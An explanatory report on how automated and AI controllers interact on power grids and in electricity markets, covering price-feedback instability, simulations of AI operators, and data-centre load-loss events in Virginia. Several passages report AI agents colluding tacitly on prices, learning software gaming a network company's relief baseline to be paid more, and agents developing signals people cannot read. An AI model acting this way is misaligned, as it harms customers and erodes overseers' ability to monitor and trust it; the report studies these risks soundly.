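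| Step | Deviation with 80 fleets | Deviation with 120 fleets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |
| 1 | −$4.00 | −$6.00 |
| 2 | +$3.20 | +$7.20 |
| 5 | −$1.64 | −$12.44 |
| 10 | +$0.54 | +$30.96 |

With 80 fleets, the price deviation shrinks by a fifth per step. With 120, it grows past 30 dollars in ten steps, which take 50 minutes in a market where the price changes every five minutes. By then demand is about 1,550 MW away from normal, up from 250 MW at the start. Real batteries have maximum charge and discharge rates, so the growth would eventually stop, but the swings would continue at that size.

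No fleet in the example is faulty. An engineer who tested one alone would find a multiplier of −0.01 and reasonably call it harmless. The failure comes from the delay in the fleets' responses. If 120 fleets could respond within the same step, a shock that would otherwise add 5 dollars to the price would add only 2.27 dollars (5 ÷ 2.2), and every extra fleet would reduce the increase further.

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, analysed a much more general version. In their model, the grid operator has the generators' cost offers but doesn't know how much consumers value electricity. It forecasts the next interval's demand from past demand and sets a price to match, and consumers then use whatever amount suits them at that price. The market settles if the ratio of the consumers' price elasticity to the producers' stays below one, but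 may not settle if the ratio is above one. (Elasticity is normally the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1%, though they also use other versions.)

In the invented market, the corresponding ratio is k × b × N. Generators there supply 50 MW more for each extra dollar (1 ÷ 0.02), and 100 fleets together cut demand by the same amount, so the limit is the point where consumers become as responsive as generators. The general test can show that a market is stable, but not that it is unstable. One of the markets that Roozbehani and colleagues examine has a ratio of 2 on the usual measure of elasticity and is still stable.

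Markets can become very volatile before they become unstable. The upper limit that Roozbehani and colleagues derive for volatility is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − ratio), so it is five times as high at a ratio of 0.9 as at 0.5. They also simulated a day of five-minute prices on a grid with average demand of about 4,000 MW. When nearly all demand responded to the price, prices were 51 times as volatile as when none did. When 70% of the usual demand did not respond to the price, demand was 2.3 times as volatile. Once the ratio was more than slightly above one, forecasting from a longer run of past demand helped only against small disturbances. Roozbehani and colleagues conclude that a small number of participants would do little harm.

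Other models give similar results through different mechanisms. Han, Witthaut and colleagues (2022), in *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response*, simulated households that use local storage to exploit changing prices. Demand moved to cheaper times as intended, but the households synchronised and produced extreme peaks. *Econophysics of adaptive power markets* (2013) found the same in a simple model in which each consumer waits for an acceptable price. *Implementing Flexible Demand* (2017) notes that day-ahead prices reflect predicted demand, so consumers who move to the cheap hours make the prediction behind those prices less accurate.

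Signals other than prices can also make automated systems all react at once. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005), in *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, studied software agents that share computing resources without central control. When reports of the resources' status are out of date, use swings back and forth because the agents all move to a machine that was idle a moment ago. One remedy the paper describes is to give out selective misinformation, which can stop all the agents from choosing the same machine.

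These are models, and economists have often expected the opposite. *Pricing of Fluctuations in Electricity Markets* (2012) reports general agreement that real-time prices can make wholesale prices less volatile. Both can be true, because below the limit a price response reduces the effect of a shortage. The Finnish study *Hintajousto loppuraportti* (2024) is closer to present conditions. It applied measured electricity consumption to model networks typical of sparsely populated areas, and found that synchronised responses can increase the load and make voltage vary more, but only moderately with today's customers. This suggests that ordinary households are not yet close to overloading their networks in this way, though the study predicts that more car charging will add to the load. It covers local wires and not the feedback through prices, so it doesn't show how far any market is from its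 limit.

### Two programs overwrite one record

Programs often coordinate through a shared record, such as a table of how much power is free at a data centre. Suppose the table shows 40 MW free, and two job schedulers each have a 30 MW job to place. Both schedulers read 40 before either updates the table. Each then writes 10 and starts its job. Together the jobs use 60 MW, which puts the site 20 MW over its limit while the table still shows 10 MW free.

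Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which program acts first. Unlike the swings in price or load, it happens without warning, and anyone who checks the table will find a believable number.

The error also becomes more likely when systems are under strain. If each scheduler updates the table once a minute at a random moment and takes 10 milliseconds between reading and writing, the two will overlap about once in 3,000 minutes, or every two days. If heavy traffic stretches the gap to six seconds, they will overlap about every five minutes. A short test would probably miss a fault that would appear on a busy day. A race of this kind between two pieces of ordinary software started a large outage at Amazon Web Services in October 2025.

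The standard fix is to number each version of the table and reject a write from any program that read an earlier version. B's write would then fail, and B would have to read the table again before starting its job. This works well as long as every program uses the same table, so it doesn't help if two companies keep separate tables of the same spare capacity.

### Patterns in groups of AI agents

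*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

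In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early language model, on different driving rules. One learned the American rule that drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian rule that they move left. Although both models had learned their rules correctly, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The same kind of failure could occur if two utilities with different emergency procedures each trained an agent on its own manual.

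Hammond and colleagues illustrate conflict with GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture, or the right to pollute. Even with the best model, the resource survived in only 54% of cases. When one agent began to take too much, others often took more too. Both experiments used models that are now far out of date. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating, but warn that conflict and collusion could get worse, since more capable agents are better at pursuing their own goals.

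Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that make these failures more likely: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust problems, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has) and security weaknesses. The price example is closest to destabilising dynamics, which they illustrate with the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden fall in US share prices that trading algorithms made worse. Network effects include failures that many agents share because they have the same underlying model.

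*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, December 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, applies similar ideas to an imagined future grid with AI agents at every level, from household appliances to cross-border trading. It describes four patterns.

In herding, a favourable forecast leads several trading agents to buy. The price rises, agents that follow trends buy too, and news of the rise brings in more buyers. Because herding agents buy more as the price rises, it keeps moving in one direction until something breaks the trend, whereas the battery fleets in the invented market buy less when the price rises, so an excessive response makes it swing.

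Tacit collusion begins when one seller's algorithm sets a slightly higher price. A rival's algorithm, which also maximises profit, matches the increase and keeps its customers. The first algorithm then keeps the price up because it earns more profit, and the sellers never communicate. Darius and colleagues cite a simulation of competing car-charging companies that showed moderate collusion of this kind. They argue that such collusion would also make the grid more fragile, but the link is weak because high, steady prices harm customers without doing much to cause a blackout.

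In one account, markets become chaotic when herding agents trade alongside agents that bet against trends and agents that send false signals to mislead the others. Bubbles form and collapse at irregular intervals, and small initial differences lead to very different prices later.

Agents that learn together, each with only a partial view of the grid, can develop their own signals, which is known as emergent communication. These signals are efficient, but people can't read them, and they keep changing, so security software has no stable baseline for normal traffic. A small fault or a false message from an attacker could then disrupt the agents' coordination in ways operators can't explain, and the failure could spread through the grid.

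All four are scenarios rather than measurements, and Darius and colleagues call their method exploratory. They assume AI agents are used even in control rooms, where AI now mostly gives advice. Agents in laboratories develop their own signals, but each step from there to a blackout is only a possibility, with no probability estimate. The grid's owners could also remove much of the risk by requiring agents to use a fixed message format. Of the four, herding is the most credible threat to the grid itself, because it needs only traders that respond alike.

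### Does ordinary control engineering already handle this?

A control engineer could reasonably reply that these are old problems with known solutions. If each fleet in the invented market moved only halfway towards its preferred demand in each step, the multiplier with 120 fleets would go from −1.2 to −0.1, and the limit would rise from 100 fleets to 300. Thousands of governors already respond to one frequency signal without working against each other, because their droop settings give each a set share of the correction. Priority rules settle conflicts between goals, and version numbers protect shared records. Roozbehani and colleagues write that there are many ways to stabilise a market with real-time prices, but that each sacrifices some efficiency or reliability.

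This reply is convincing wherever one organisation can set the rules for every device. Ford points out that most control theory assumes a "master system architect" who can control, or at least describe, all the interacting loops. Cloud companies keep their control loops secret from one another for commercial reasons. The grid operator in the model by Roozbehani and colleagues also lacks half the information. A halfway setting works well for 120 fleets but badly for 400, so whoever chooses it needs to know roughly how many fleets there are, and how strongly and how late they respond. A grid operator can at least make such settings a condition of connection, whereas a cloud customer cannot impose them on its provider.

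Learning makes the problem harder because the strength of the response can change after everyone has agreed on the settings. The invented market is stable with 80 fleets, but if each fleet's software learned to respond more than a quarter more strongly, the market would pass its stability limit even with no new batteries. Software might learn to do this because batteries earn more from strong responses when prices swing widely. But learning could also flatten the swings if the software learned their pattern and moved demand into the next cheap step in advance.

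Theory doesn't establish which effect would be stronger. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Under modest conditions, a single learner will eventually find the best strategy, but several learners can cycle through strategies without settling on one, because each is adapting to others that are also changing. In some mathematical models, chaos becomes normal as the number of learners grows. But most of this research uses small abstract games and simple learners, and in early 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no such chaos in the most advanced AI systems. The research institute RAND has run a more direct test by simulating AI operators on a shared grid.

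Identical software may be a more immediate concern than learning itself. Suppose half of the 120 fleets responded two steps late instead of one. The swings would then die away, by more than a fifth per step on average, and the limit would be 200 fleets. This protection would be an unplanned result of manufacturers making different products, and it would disappear if all the fleets used one company's model. Hammond and colleagues raise the same concern about a handful of AI models making decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. Identical fixed-rule devices also carry this risk, as British generators showed when they disconnected together in August 2019. AI would therefore add to the risk mainly by making one supplier's software much more common.

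AI also makes the result harder to check. Engineers cannot work out a learned controller's response from a rule, as they can for a governor, and an update to the model can make earlier tests obsolete. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a comment that systems of many agents are more a catalyst of other risks than a risk of their own. That fits the mechanisms described here, since all of them existed before AI. A grid operator could estimate the multiplier for its own market from records of price and demand, but if learning software controlled much of that demand, the operator would have to repeat the estimate after every major update.

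## What do simulations of AI operators on a shared grid show?

Several AI systems on one simulated grid can do worse together than each would alone, but the cause differs between simulations. In the most dramatic case, a RAND working paper, a few AI operators improved a grid but a larger number sent it into a lasting decline, for reasons that had little to do with AI. More recent experiments, with software that actually learns, have produced milder problems, mainly low local voltage and high prices.

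### RAND's game

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted a model that Wang and colleagues had published in 2020. Its players are generators, which choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which choose how much power to take for groups of consumers. Their payoffs are:

generator's payoff = −(α × output² + β × output) − λ × mismatch

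aggregator's payoff = value of the power it takes − λ × mismatch

The numbers α and β set the generator's costs. The mismatch is the gap between total generation and total demand, including line losses, and λ is large enough to give every operator a reason to close it. The grid's welfare is the aggregators' total benefits minus the generators' costs and the mismatch penalty, which is counted once.

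When an operator's choice changes its own payoff, welfare changes by exactly the same amount. Game theorists call this a potential game. An operator can reduce welfare only through a choice that also lowers its own payoff, so these operators don't have the opposed goals that brought home batteries and a transformer controller into conflict over one load.

In each round, the simulation cuts some operators off from the communication network and picks one operator to reconsider its level of output or demand. If that operator is still connected, it chooses by a rule called softmax:

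probability of an option = exp(T × its payoff) ÷ sum of exp(T × payoff) over all the options considered

The operator is more likely to pick better options, but every option has some chance of being picked. If T × payoff is 5 lower for one option than for the best one, the operator picks it about 1/148 as often as the best one. Doubling T lowers that ratio to about 1/22,000.

Tapia and colleagues modelled AI in four ways.

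| What AI improves | How operators with AI differ | Result as AI spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Range of options | They consider every possible level, while others consider only levels near their present one | Faster gains at first, then collapses |
| Speed | The simulation picks them more often | Stable |
| Communications | They are half as likely to be cut off | Stable |
| Choice | They have a higher T, so they pick the best option more often | Stable |

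The simulations gave each capability to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 generators and the same number of aggregators, to six generators alone, or to six aggregators alone. Each setting had 50 runs of 1,000 rounds.

Only the wider range of options did harm. The best possible welfare in this game is close to zero. With one AI operator of each type, welfare rose slowly to about −15,000. With a few more (the paper gives both three and six of each type for the same chart), it reached about −16,000 much sooner and stayed fairly steady. With more operators still, it rose even faster, but more and more runs then fell towards about −4.5 million and did not recover.

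The collapses began with rare bad choices. An operator with AI considers its whole range of settings, so a bad choice can be a huge change, such as a generator dropping most of its output. The next operator picked may be unable to compensate, because an aggregator has limited ability to offset a generator's mistake, every operator has physical limits, and the next one may make a mistake too. Operators without AI also choose badly at times, but they can only make small changes, which the next operator can usually correct.

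When Tapia and colleagues restricted the AI operators to levels near their current ones, the collapses stopped and welfare settled at about −970,000. That loss is less than a quarter of the loss in a collapse, but about 65 times the loss in the best runs. They think a wider limit might close much of the gap with the best runs. Welfare is measured in the game's own units, which depend on λ, so these figures can't be converted into megawatts or money.

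### How much of the result is about AI?

The replication of the base model was imperfect in an important way. Like Wang and colleagues, Tapia and colleagues found a stable equilibrium far below zero, at about −4.5 million. Only Tapia and colleagues found a second, much better level near zero, from which runs could fall. They did not have the original code, and their starting conditions or parameters may have been different.

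In the original rules, every operator considers its whole range. Tapia and colleagues kept that rule for operators with AI and gave everyone else a narrower range. Adding AI operators therefore moves the simulation back towards the base game, which already collapsed in their version. One could describe the same runs without mentioning AI, as showing that cautious operators stabilise a grid otherwise prone to collapse.

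They also suggest that the lower level may be the game's true equilibrium, and that the gap between the levels may be the "price of anarchy", which is what a group loses when self-interested players decide separately. This seems inconsistent with the payoffs. At the highest possible welfare, no operator could gain by moving alone, so that level is also an equilibrium. Runs leave it because of the randomness in the softmax rule.

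The simulated AI doesn't learn, either. An operator with AI applies the same formula in round 1,000 as in round 1, even if a large jump ended badly in round 10. It also doesn't choose more reliably from its longer list of options, because the main runs changed one capability at a time. Software that could evaluate every option would probably also be better at avoiding the terrible ones. Changing one capability at a time also limits what can be concluded from the stable results for the other capabilities. In the runs that tested speed, every operator had the narrow range, so none could make the kind of jump that caused the collapses. An operator with both speed and a wide range might be worse than one with only speed or only a wide range.

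Assuming rare bad moves is defensible, since agents built on language models behave somewhat randomly. But a simulation can't establish how rare they are, and the "critical mass" of AI operators that Tapia and colleagues describe depends on that rate. Suppose, for illustration, that each AI turn has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a ruinous move and that no run ever recovers. If AI operators take 100 of the 1,000 turns, about 10% of runs will collapse. If they take 500, 39% will, and if they take all of them, 63%. In this example the risk rises gradually, with no threshold, and making the run ten times as long would raise the 10% to 63%. So the settings that looked safe after 1,000 rounds might not have looked safe after 10,000.

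RAND's later summary for general readers instead attributes the result to operators without AI struggling to understand and respond to the AI operators' unexpected moves. However, the model doesn't represent whether operators understand a move. Operators without AI do have trouble compensating for a large swing, because they can only take small steps, but according to the working paper they slowed the damage. If their confusion were the cause, the grid should have improved as AI operators replaced them, and it got worse.

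Tapia and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one algorithm and that others, such as those that improve by small steps, might do better. Their paper is reasonable support for limiting how far any one operator can move at a time, but weak evidence that AI operators would destabilise a grid.

### Benefits in a cold European week

RAND also used data from a very cold week in Europe to model how AI could help a grid under strain. The most useful application was load reduction, in which AI adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. In the model, this more than doubled energy reserves and lowered average costs by around 10%. Load shifting, which moves electricity use to cheaper hours, barely changed prices but improved reserves and prevented sharp fluctuations in demand. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

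These figures don't offset the collapses in the working paper, because this model estimates reserves and costs in a particular week, while the working paper's model tracks an abstract score in a game. Spare power is also most valuable in a cold week, so the benefit in an ordinary week could well be smaller. The large differences between applications are more informative. In *The use of AI for improving energy security*, van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024) advise energy companies to get the expertise to weigh risk against opportunity before they deploy AI. Given these numbers, a company could easily reach a different decision for building controls than for turbines.

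### Learning controllers on the same wires

A small simulated neighbourhood provides a more convincing example of AI controllers that work individually but fail when used together. In *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation*, Liu, Giraldo and colleagues (2025) placed three batteries on a standard 18-node low-voltage network. Each battery could charge or discharge at up to 60 kW, and its controller learned by trial and error to keep the local voltage within 5% of normal. The controllers trained separately, using only data from their own meters.

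All three controllers worked as intended when tested one at a time. They discharged their batteries when heavy demand pulled the voltage down and recharged them for later use when the voltage was well within limits. One battery sometimes failed to hold the voltage up, but only because it had reached its maximum power. When the three controllers ran together, they all charged at once when the voltage was well within limits, which pushed it below the 5% limit. No controller was faulty, but none had trained in a neighbourhood where other batteries reacted to the same conditions.

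Liu and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, the controllers shared their planned actions and made the smallest changes that would keep the voltage in range. This greatly reduced the violations with three batteries but was not enough with six. The other multiplied every action by a fixed factor. With three batteries the factor had to be above about 0.5, since smaller actions left too little power to support the voltage. With six it had to be below about 0.4, so no single setting worked for both groups. A network company might therefore have to change the factor as more households bought batteries.

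Controllers that share a goal can still interfere with one another while they learn. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) describes work with the Dutch grid operator TenneT on simulated grids in which each region has an agent that proposes changes to how lines connect inside substations. A coordinator then picks one proposal. The larger of the two grids had 14 nodes and ran for up to four simulated weeks in five-minute steps. In its harder version, a simulated opponent kept disconnecting lines.

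A rule-based program that simulated the possible changes and chose the best one kept this grid running 96% of the time without the opponent, but only 7.7% of the time with it. A single learning agent did worse than the program when the opponent was present. A system with a learned coordinator and learning regional agents eventually did better than both. The best system had a learned coordinator and regional agents that followed fixed rules, although only some of its training runs reached the high scores. Systems with rule-based coordinators and learning agents did much worse than a single learning agent, even on the easier tests.

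De Mol and colleagues think that training two levels at once causes problems because each level can learn from a poor result that the other caused. For example, a regional agent may make a good proposal that the coordinator passes over, or the reverse. *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (2026) describes the same problem among independent learners in local energy markets. This problem may be why the best system had only one part that learned.

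In *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues (2025) also put a manager in charge of separate agents, one for each power line. Designs like these suit a single grid company that can appoint a manager. They don't cover the harder case of several companies whose software has different aims and no common manager.

### AI bidders in electricity markets

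Markets do bring together rival companies, and researchers can simulate them with far more participants. The largest of these experiments, *PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026), simulates five kinds of electricity market in which the participants are programs that learn only from their own profits.

In a day-ahead market on a simplified British grid, 66 generators learned how far above cost to bid. They settled near 1.5 times their cost with every learning method. A generator that then raised its bid alone gained nothing, so the high prices needed no cooperation, although all 66 would have earned much more if they had bid twice their cost together. On two other test grids, bids were only 1.07 to 1.29 times cost. In the British real-time market, where a generator that bids high tends to lose sales to competitors, one method brought bids down to 1.04 times cost and the others to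 between 1.24 and 1.40. The market's rules therefore affected bids at least as much as the learning method did.

Two of the other markets matter more for the physical grid. In one, 1,200 Belgian households with solar panels and batteries traded power with each other every 15 minutes. When only one battery followed a fixed schedule of charging at midday and discharging in the evening, its owner gained about €1.13 a day. As more households copied the schedule, midday prices rose and evening prices fell, and the gain disappeared once 210 to 240 households followed it. Price responses like this limit herding because latecomers have no reason to join.

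In the other, a local network company paid groups of batteries to relieve an overloaded line. Although it wasn't programmed to do so, the software learned to schedule charging that loaded the line further, which led the company to buy more relief. The share of periods in which the company had to buy relief rose from 5.0% to 18.7% with 24 groups of batteries, and from 4.9% to 15.4% with 34. Pan and colleagues largely removed the effect, without changing the learning software, by leaving this charging out of the baseline that determined how much relief the company bought.

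High prices can also come from tacit collusion. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) tried to distinguish it from high prices that arise without cooperation. They trained four generators for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 market settings, then examined three of the most suspicious settings by forcing one generator to pursue short-term profit. In two of them, the other generators punished the defector by cutting their bids, which reduced its profit, and later raised them again. This pattern is consistent with collusion. In the third, the others did not punish the defector, and grid bottlenecks better explained the high prices.

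When Seredyński and Tsaousoglou retrained the generators with almost no memory and little weight on future profits, the punishment disappeared but bids stayed high. This suggests that bottlenecks were helping to keep prices high even in the two cases that looked like collusion. They had chosen all three settings because they looked suspicious, so finding apparent collusion in two of them doesn't show how common it would be in general.

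Language models behave differently because they can bid sensibly from the first round. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026), GPT-5-mini played ten buyers and ten sellers over 100 rounds of trading. Buyers could always get power from the utility for 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and sellers could always sell to it for 10, so the equilibrium price was 15. The price began at about 14 cents and climbed to about 18 without levelling off. Sellers kept asking for slightly more, and buyers kept accepting because even 18 cents was better than 20. Trading with each other instead of the utility saved buyers and sellers a combined 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the buyers' share of this fell from 6 cents to 2. A simple learning program took about 40 rounds to learn to trade reliably and settled at 16.5 cents.

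These simulations can be checked against a real market. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studied large batteries in Australia, where two systems, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, place the bids for two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier is known. Eschenbaum recalculated market results with altered bids to see what each battery could have earned. In the evening peak, batteries held back power they could have sold at a profit when selling it would have reduced the earnings of other owners' batteries that used the same software. This happened only where one supplier's software controlled more than roughly 30% of the battery capacity that was close to setting the price. The estimated cost to consumers was $5.5 million a year, which is small for a national market.

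Eschenbaum also found that batteries with the same software changed their bids together, and more closely after July 2025, when the market began to publish how much energy each region's batteries held. This information also helped the batteries save energy for hours when power was scarce. The finding is evidence that a shared supplier makes separately owned equipment respond alike, at least in how it bids.

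### From simulated grids to real ones

None of these simulations could have shown the fastest kind of automated escalation, because their time steps are too long. The voltage experiment used 15-minute data, the substation experiment moved in five-minute steps, and the markets cleared at intervals of 15 minutes or longer. A simulation that calculates the grid's state every five minutes will miss most of what happens when one protection system trips and others respond. The RAND game has no lines that can overload, so a collapse in the game is a drop in a score rather than a series of cascading failures.

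The test grids are also small. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of learning software for this purpose, calls the gap between simulator test cases and real grids a significant challenge. A real grid has thousands of nodes, and staff at several companies who can telephone each other, override a bid or take a battery out of service. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their software's behaviour as a prediction of what real companies would do.

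Simplified simulations can overstate dangers as well as miss them. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) argues that simulations overstate the peaks that home batteries would cause on local grids, because the simulations hold prices fixed even as thousands of batteries respond to those prices. The Belgian households show how strongly batteries can move prices, at least in a market without the delay that caused price swings in the invented example of 120 battery fleets.

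Assumptions about adoption are another weak point. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) observes that much of the research on coordinating artificial agents assumes everyone adopts them, whereas real adoption is voluntary and gradual. RAND's attempt to vary the number of AI operators was valuable for this reason. But RAND's operators with AI could set their own output or demand anywhere in their range, while today's control rooms use AI mainly for advice, so RAND's numbers of AI operators can't be compared with those on any real grid.

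A simulation can show that a failure is possible under stated rules. How often that failure would happen on a real grid depends on quantities that must be measured, such as how often an AI controller makes a very bad choice and how many neighbouring controllers would make the same one. Eschenbaum could test for shared behaviour because Australian batteries' bids are recorded every five minutes. To test the neighbourhood voltage result in the same way, researchers would need records of each battery's commands and the local voltage, timed by a common clock, from streets where several learning controllers already operate.

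## What happened when protection systems on the grid and in data centres disconnected together?

In July 2024 and again in July 2026, a short circuit on a single power line in Northern Virginia led many data centres to disconnect from the grid at almost the same time. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand the first time and about 3,800 MW the second. Neither event caused a blackout. The relays, timers and battery systems involved followed fixed rules, and nearly all worked as intended. Together, the two events are the best-documented case of grid and data-centre automation interacting to make a disturbance worse, although neither was an AI failure.

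### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and left a permanent short circuit. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, published the following January, breakers isolated the line within 42 milliseconds. Automatic equipment then switched it back on, a step called reclosing. This usually restores an overhead line because most faults are brief, such as those caused by lightning or a branch that falls clear.

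Engineers had set this line to attempt reconnection three times, with the attempts staggered between its two ends. Because the fault was permanent, every attempt recreated it. The line faulted six times in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted no more than 66 milliseconds and cut local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

Data centres responded according to the type of uninterruptible power supply (UPS) they had. A battery UPS takes over during a voltage dip and returns the servers to the grid once voltage recovers, so the grid loses the load only briefly. A rotary UPS draws on a spinning flywheel while a diesel engine starts, and someone usually has to switch the site back to the grid by hand. Many sites also had a scheme that counted dips and typically moved the whole site to backup power after three within a minute, where it stayed until staff reconnected it. Bauer (2025), a NERC engineer,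 calls this "3 strikes you're out" in the slides *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*.

At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW left the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss reached about 1,500 MW. All of it was data-centre load, and utility equipment disconnected none of it. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Local voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which hold voltage up when demand is heavy.

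NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the grid's reclosing equipment and the data centres' dip counters. The reclosing equipment re-energises a line to test whether a fault has cleared, and each test of this fault caused another dip. The counters treat repeated dips as a sign of an unreliable supply, so they counted the grid's routine tests as further faults.

NERC's timings also show that a small change would have kept the counters from acting. The first four dips fell within 22 seconds. If the second attempt to reconnect the line had come a minute after the first, with the later intervals unchanged, no minute would have contained three dips. The drawback is that the line would have stayed out of service about 45 seconds longer whenever a fault had cleared but the first attempt had failed. Sites with stricter counters, or with a rotary UPS, would still have disconnected.

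### The same sequence two years later

PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, had a similar event in the same area on 17 February 2025, also of about 1,500 MW. The largest such event in PJM's history came at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the early findings of PJM and the local utility, Dominion Energy. One of a pair of conductors on a 230-kilovolt line had pulled out of its metal sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the sleeve overheat. Breakers cleared every fault in two to three cycles (33 to 50 milliseconds), and no relay misoperated. One data centre, however, fed current back into the fault.

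Dominion's timeline has almost exactly the same spacing as the one from 2024.

| Seconds after the first fault | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Second reclosing attempt, first end of the line | 16 | 16 |
| Second attempt, other end | 21 | 21 |
| Third attempt, first end | 76 | 76 |
| Third attempt, other end | 82 | 81 |
| Main loss of data-centre load | 16 (1,260 MW) | 24 (2,970 MW) |
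| Second loss | – | 91 (1,099 MW) |

In its 2025 review, NERC had advised grid companies to consider data centres' sensitivity when setting up reclosing. The reclosing attempts on this line still matched the 2024 timing to within a second. PJM attributes the loss to poor voltage ride-through and does not single out counting schemes, but the matching times make them an obvious possible cause.

The cause of the second wave is less clear. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, voltage rose when the first wave disconnected, and more data centres disconnected in response. This would be automated escalation in the full sense, because one group's protective action triggered the next group's. Dominion preliminarily concluded instead that load disconnected during the reclosing events, and its timeline puts the second wave ten seconds after the last reclosing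 attempt. Both causes may have contributed. Fewer reclosing attempts would help in either case, but if high voltage was the main cause, data centres also have to tolerate the voltage surge when nearby data centres disconnect.

PJM's readings show that total demand had already dropped from 99,984 to 96,205 MW by 7:56:45, nearly a minute before the time Dominion gives for the second wave. The two waves also add up to 4,069 MW, more than the total either organisation reports. Some of the load in the first wave may have reconnected before the load in the second disconnected, or the clocks and sampling intervals may differ.

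The loss was 3.8% of PJM's demand but 22% of the demand in Dominion's zone. McLaughlin reported for Reuters that day that the voltage disturbance could be felt from Washington to Chicago. Several responses contained the disturbance. Relays switched off capacitor banks as voltage rose, and operators switched off more banks and connected reactors, which lower voltage. Nearby generators also adjusted automatically to lower voltage. PJM's area control error rose from −246 to +3,928 MW, and its staff lowered generation to bring the error back within limits in nine minutes, well under the 30 allowed. The data centres returned within half an hour.

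People handled the recovery well but had little chance of preventing the loss. On Dominion's timeline, 52 seconds passed between the first wave and the third reclosing attempt. To stop that attempt, a dispatcher would have had to notice in that time that nearly 3,000 MW was missing, connect the loss with the repeated reclosing attempts on one line, and block them.

### The rise in frequency and the risk of a sudden return

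If frequency rises in proportion to the load lost, the 2024 event gives a forecast for 2026:

expected rise = 0.047 × 3,800 ÷ 1,500 = 0.119 hertz

The measured peak was 60.092 hertz, so the rise was about a quarter smaller than this estimate. One possible reason is that the load left in two steps, which gave generators time to respond between them. The first wave alone would give a rise of 0.047 × 2,970 ÷ 1,500, or 0.093 hertz, almost exactly the measured figure. Some of that agreement must be luck, because frequency is rarely at exactly 60 hertz beforehand and the generators running on a July morning differ from those running on a July evening. If PJM's readings are right and nearly all the load had left by 7:56:45, the two-step explanation is wrong, and the more likely reason is that more generation was ready to respond.

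Either way, frequency was not the main danger, because PJM belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of eastern North America. At the 2026 rate, demand would have to drop suddenly by almost 50,000 MW to raise frequency to 61.2 hertz, the highest at which PJM wants data centres to run indefinitely. The same event would be much more serious on a smaller grid. With the Texas grid at its minimum inertia of 100 gigawatt-seconds, a loss of 3,800 MW of demand would initially raise frequency by 60 × 3.8 ÷ (2 × 100), or 1.14 hertz per second.

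Voltage was the more pressing problem in Virginia because the lost load was concentrated in a few counties. When demand falls, lines and transformers carry less current and so lose less voltage, while the capacitor banks keep raising it.

Operators correct this by setting up the network for low demand, so a sudden return of demand can be as dangerous as a sudden loss. If all 3,800 MW came back at once while fewer generators were running, capacitor banks were switched off and reactors were switched on, frequency would fall and local voltage would sag. A deep enough sag could send the same data centres back to their batteries. NERC reports no significant trouble with reconnection in 2024, but it warns that large loads need to reconnect at a controlled rate, just as generators do when starting up. In 2026, the load returned over 30 minutes, at an average of about 127 MW a minute.

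Returning load quickly is safe only very soon after a dip. Two seconds after a fault, power plants are still producing almost as much as before, so the load should return immediately. Half an hour later, their output has come down, and the load should return in stages. A UPS that measures only its own supply voltage cannot distinguish between these situations.

### When the chain did not stop: Spain and Portugal

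In the blackout of 28 April 2025 in mainland Spain and Portugal, power plants disconnected rather than data centres, but the disconnections also raised the voltage, and the high voltage caused more disconnections. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, found many interacting causes in its final report (2026), including oscillations earlier in the day, weak voltage control, and the rapid disconnection of generators in Spain.

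Grid operators manage voltage partly through reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing useful work. A plant that absorbs reactive power holds voltage down. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the local voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less and voltage rose.

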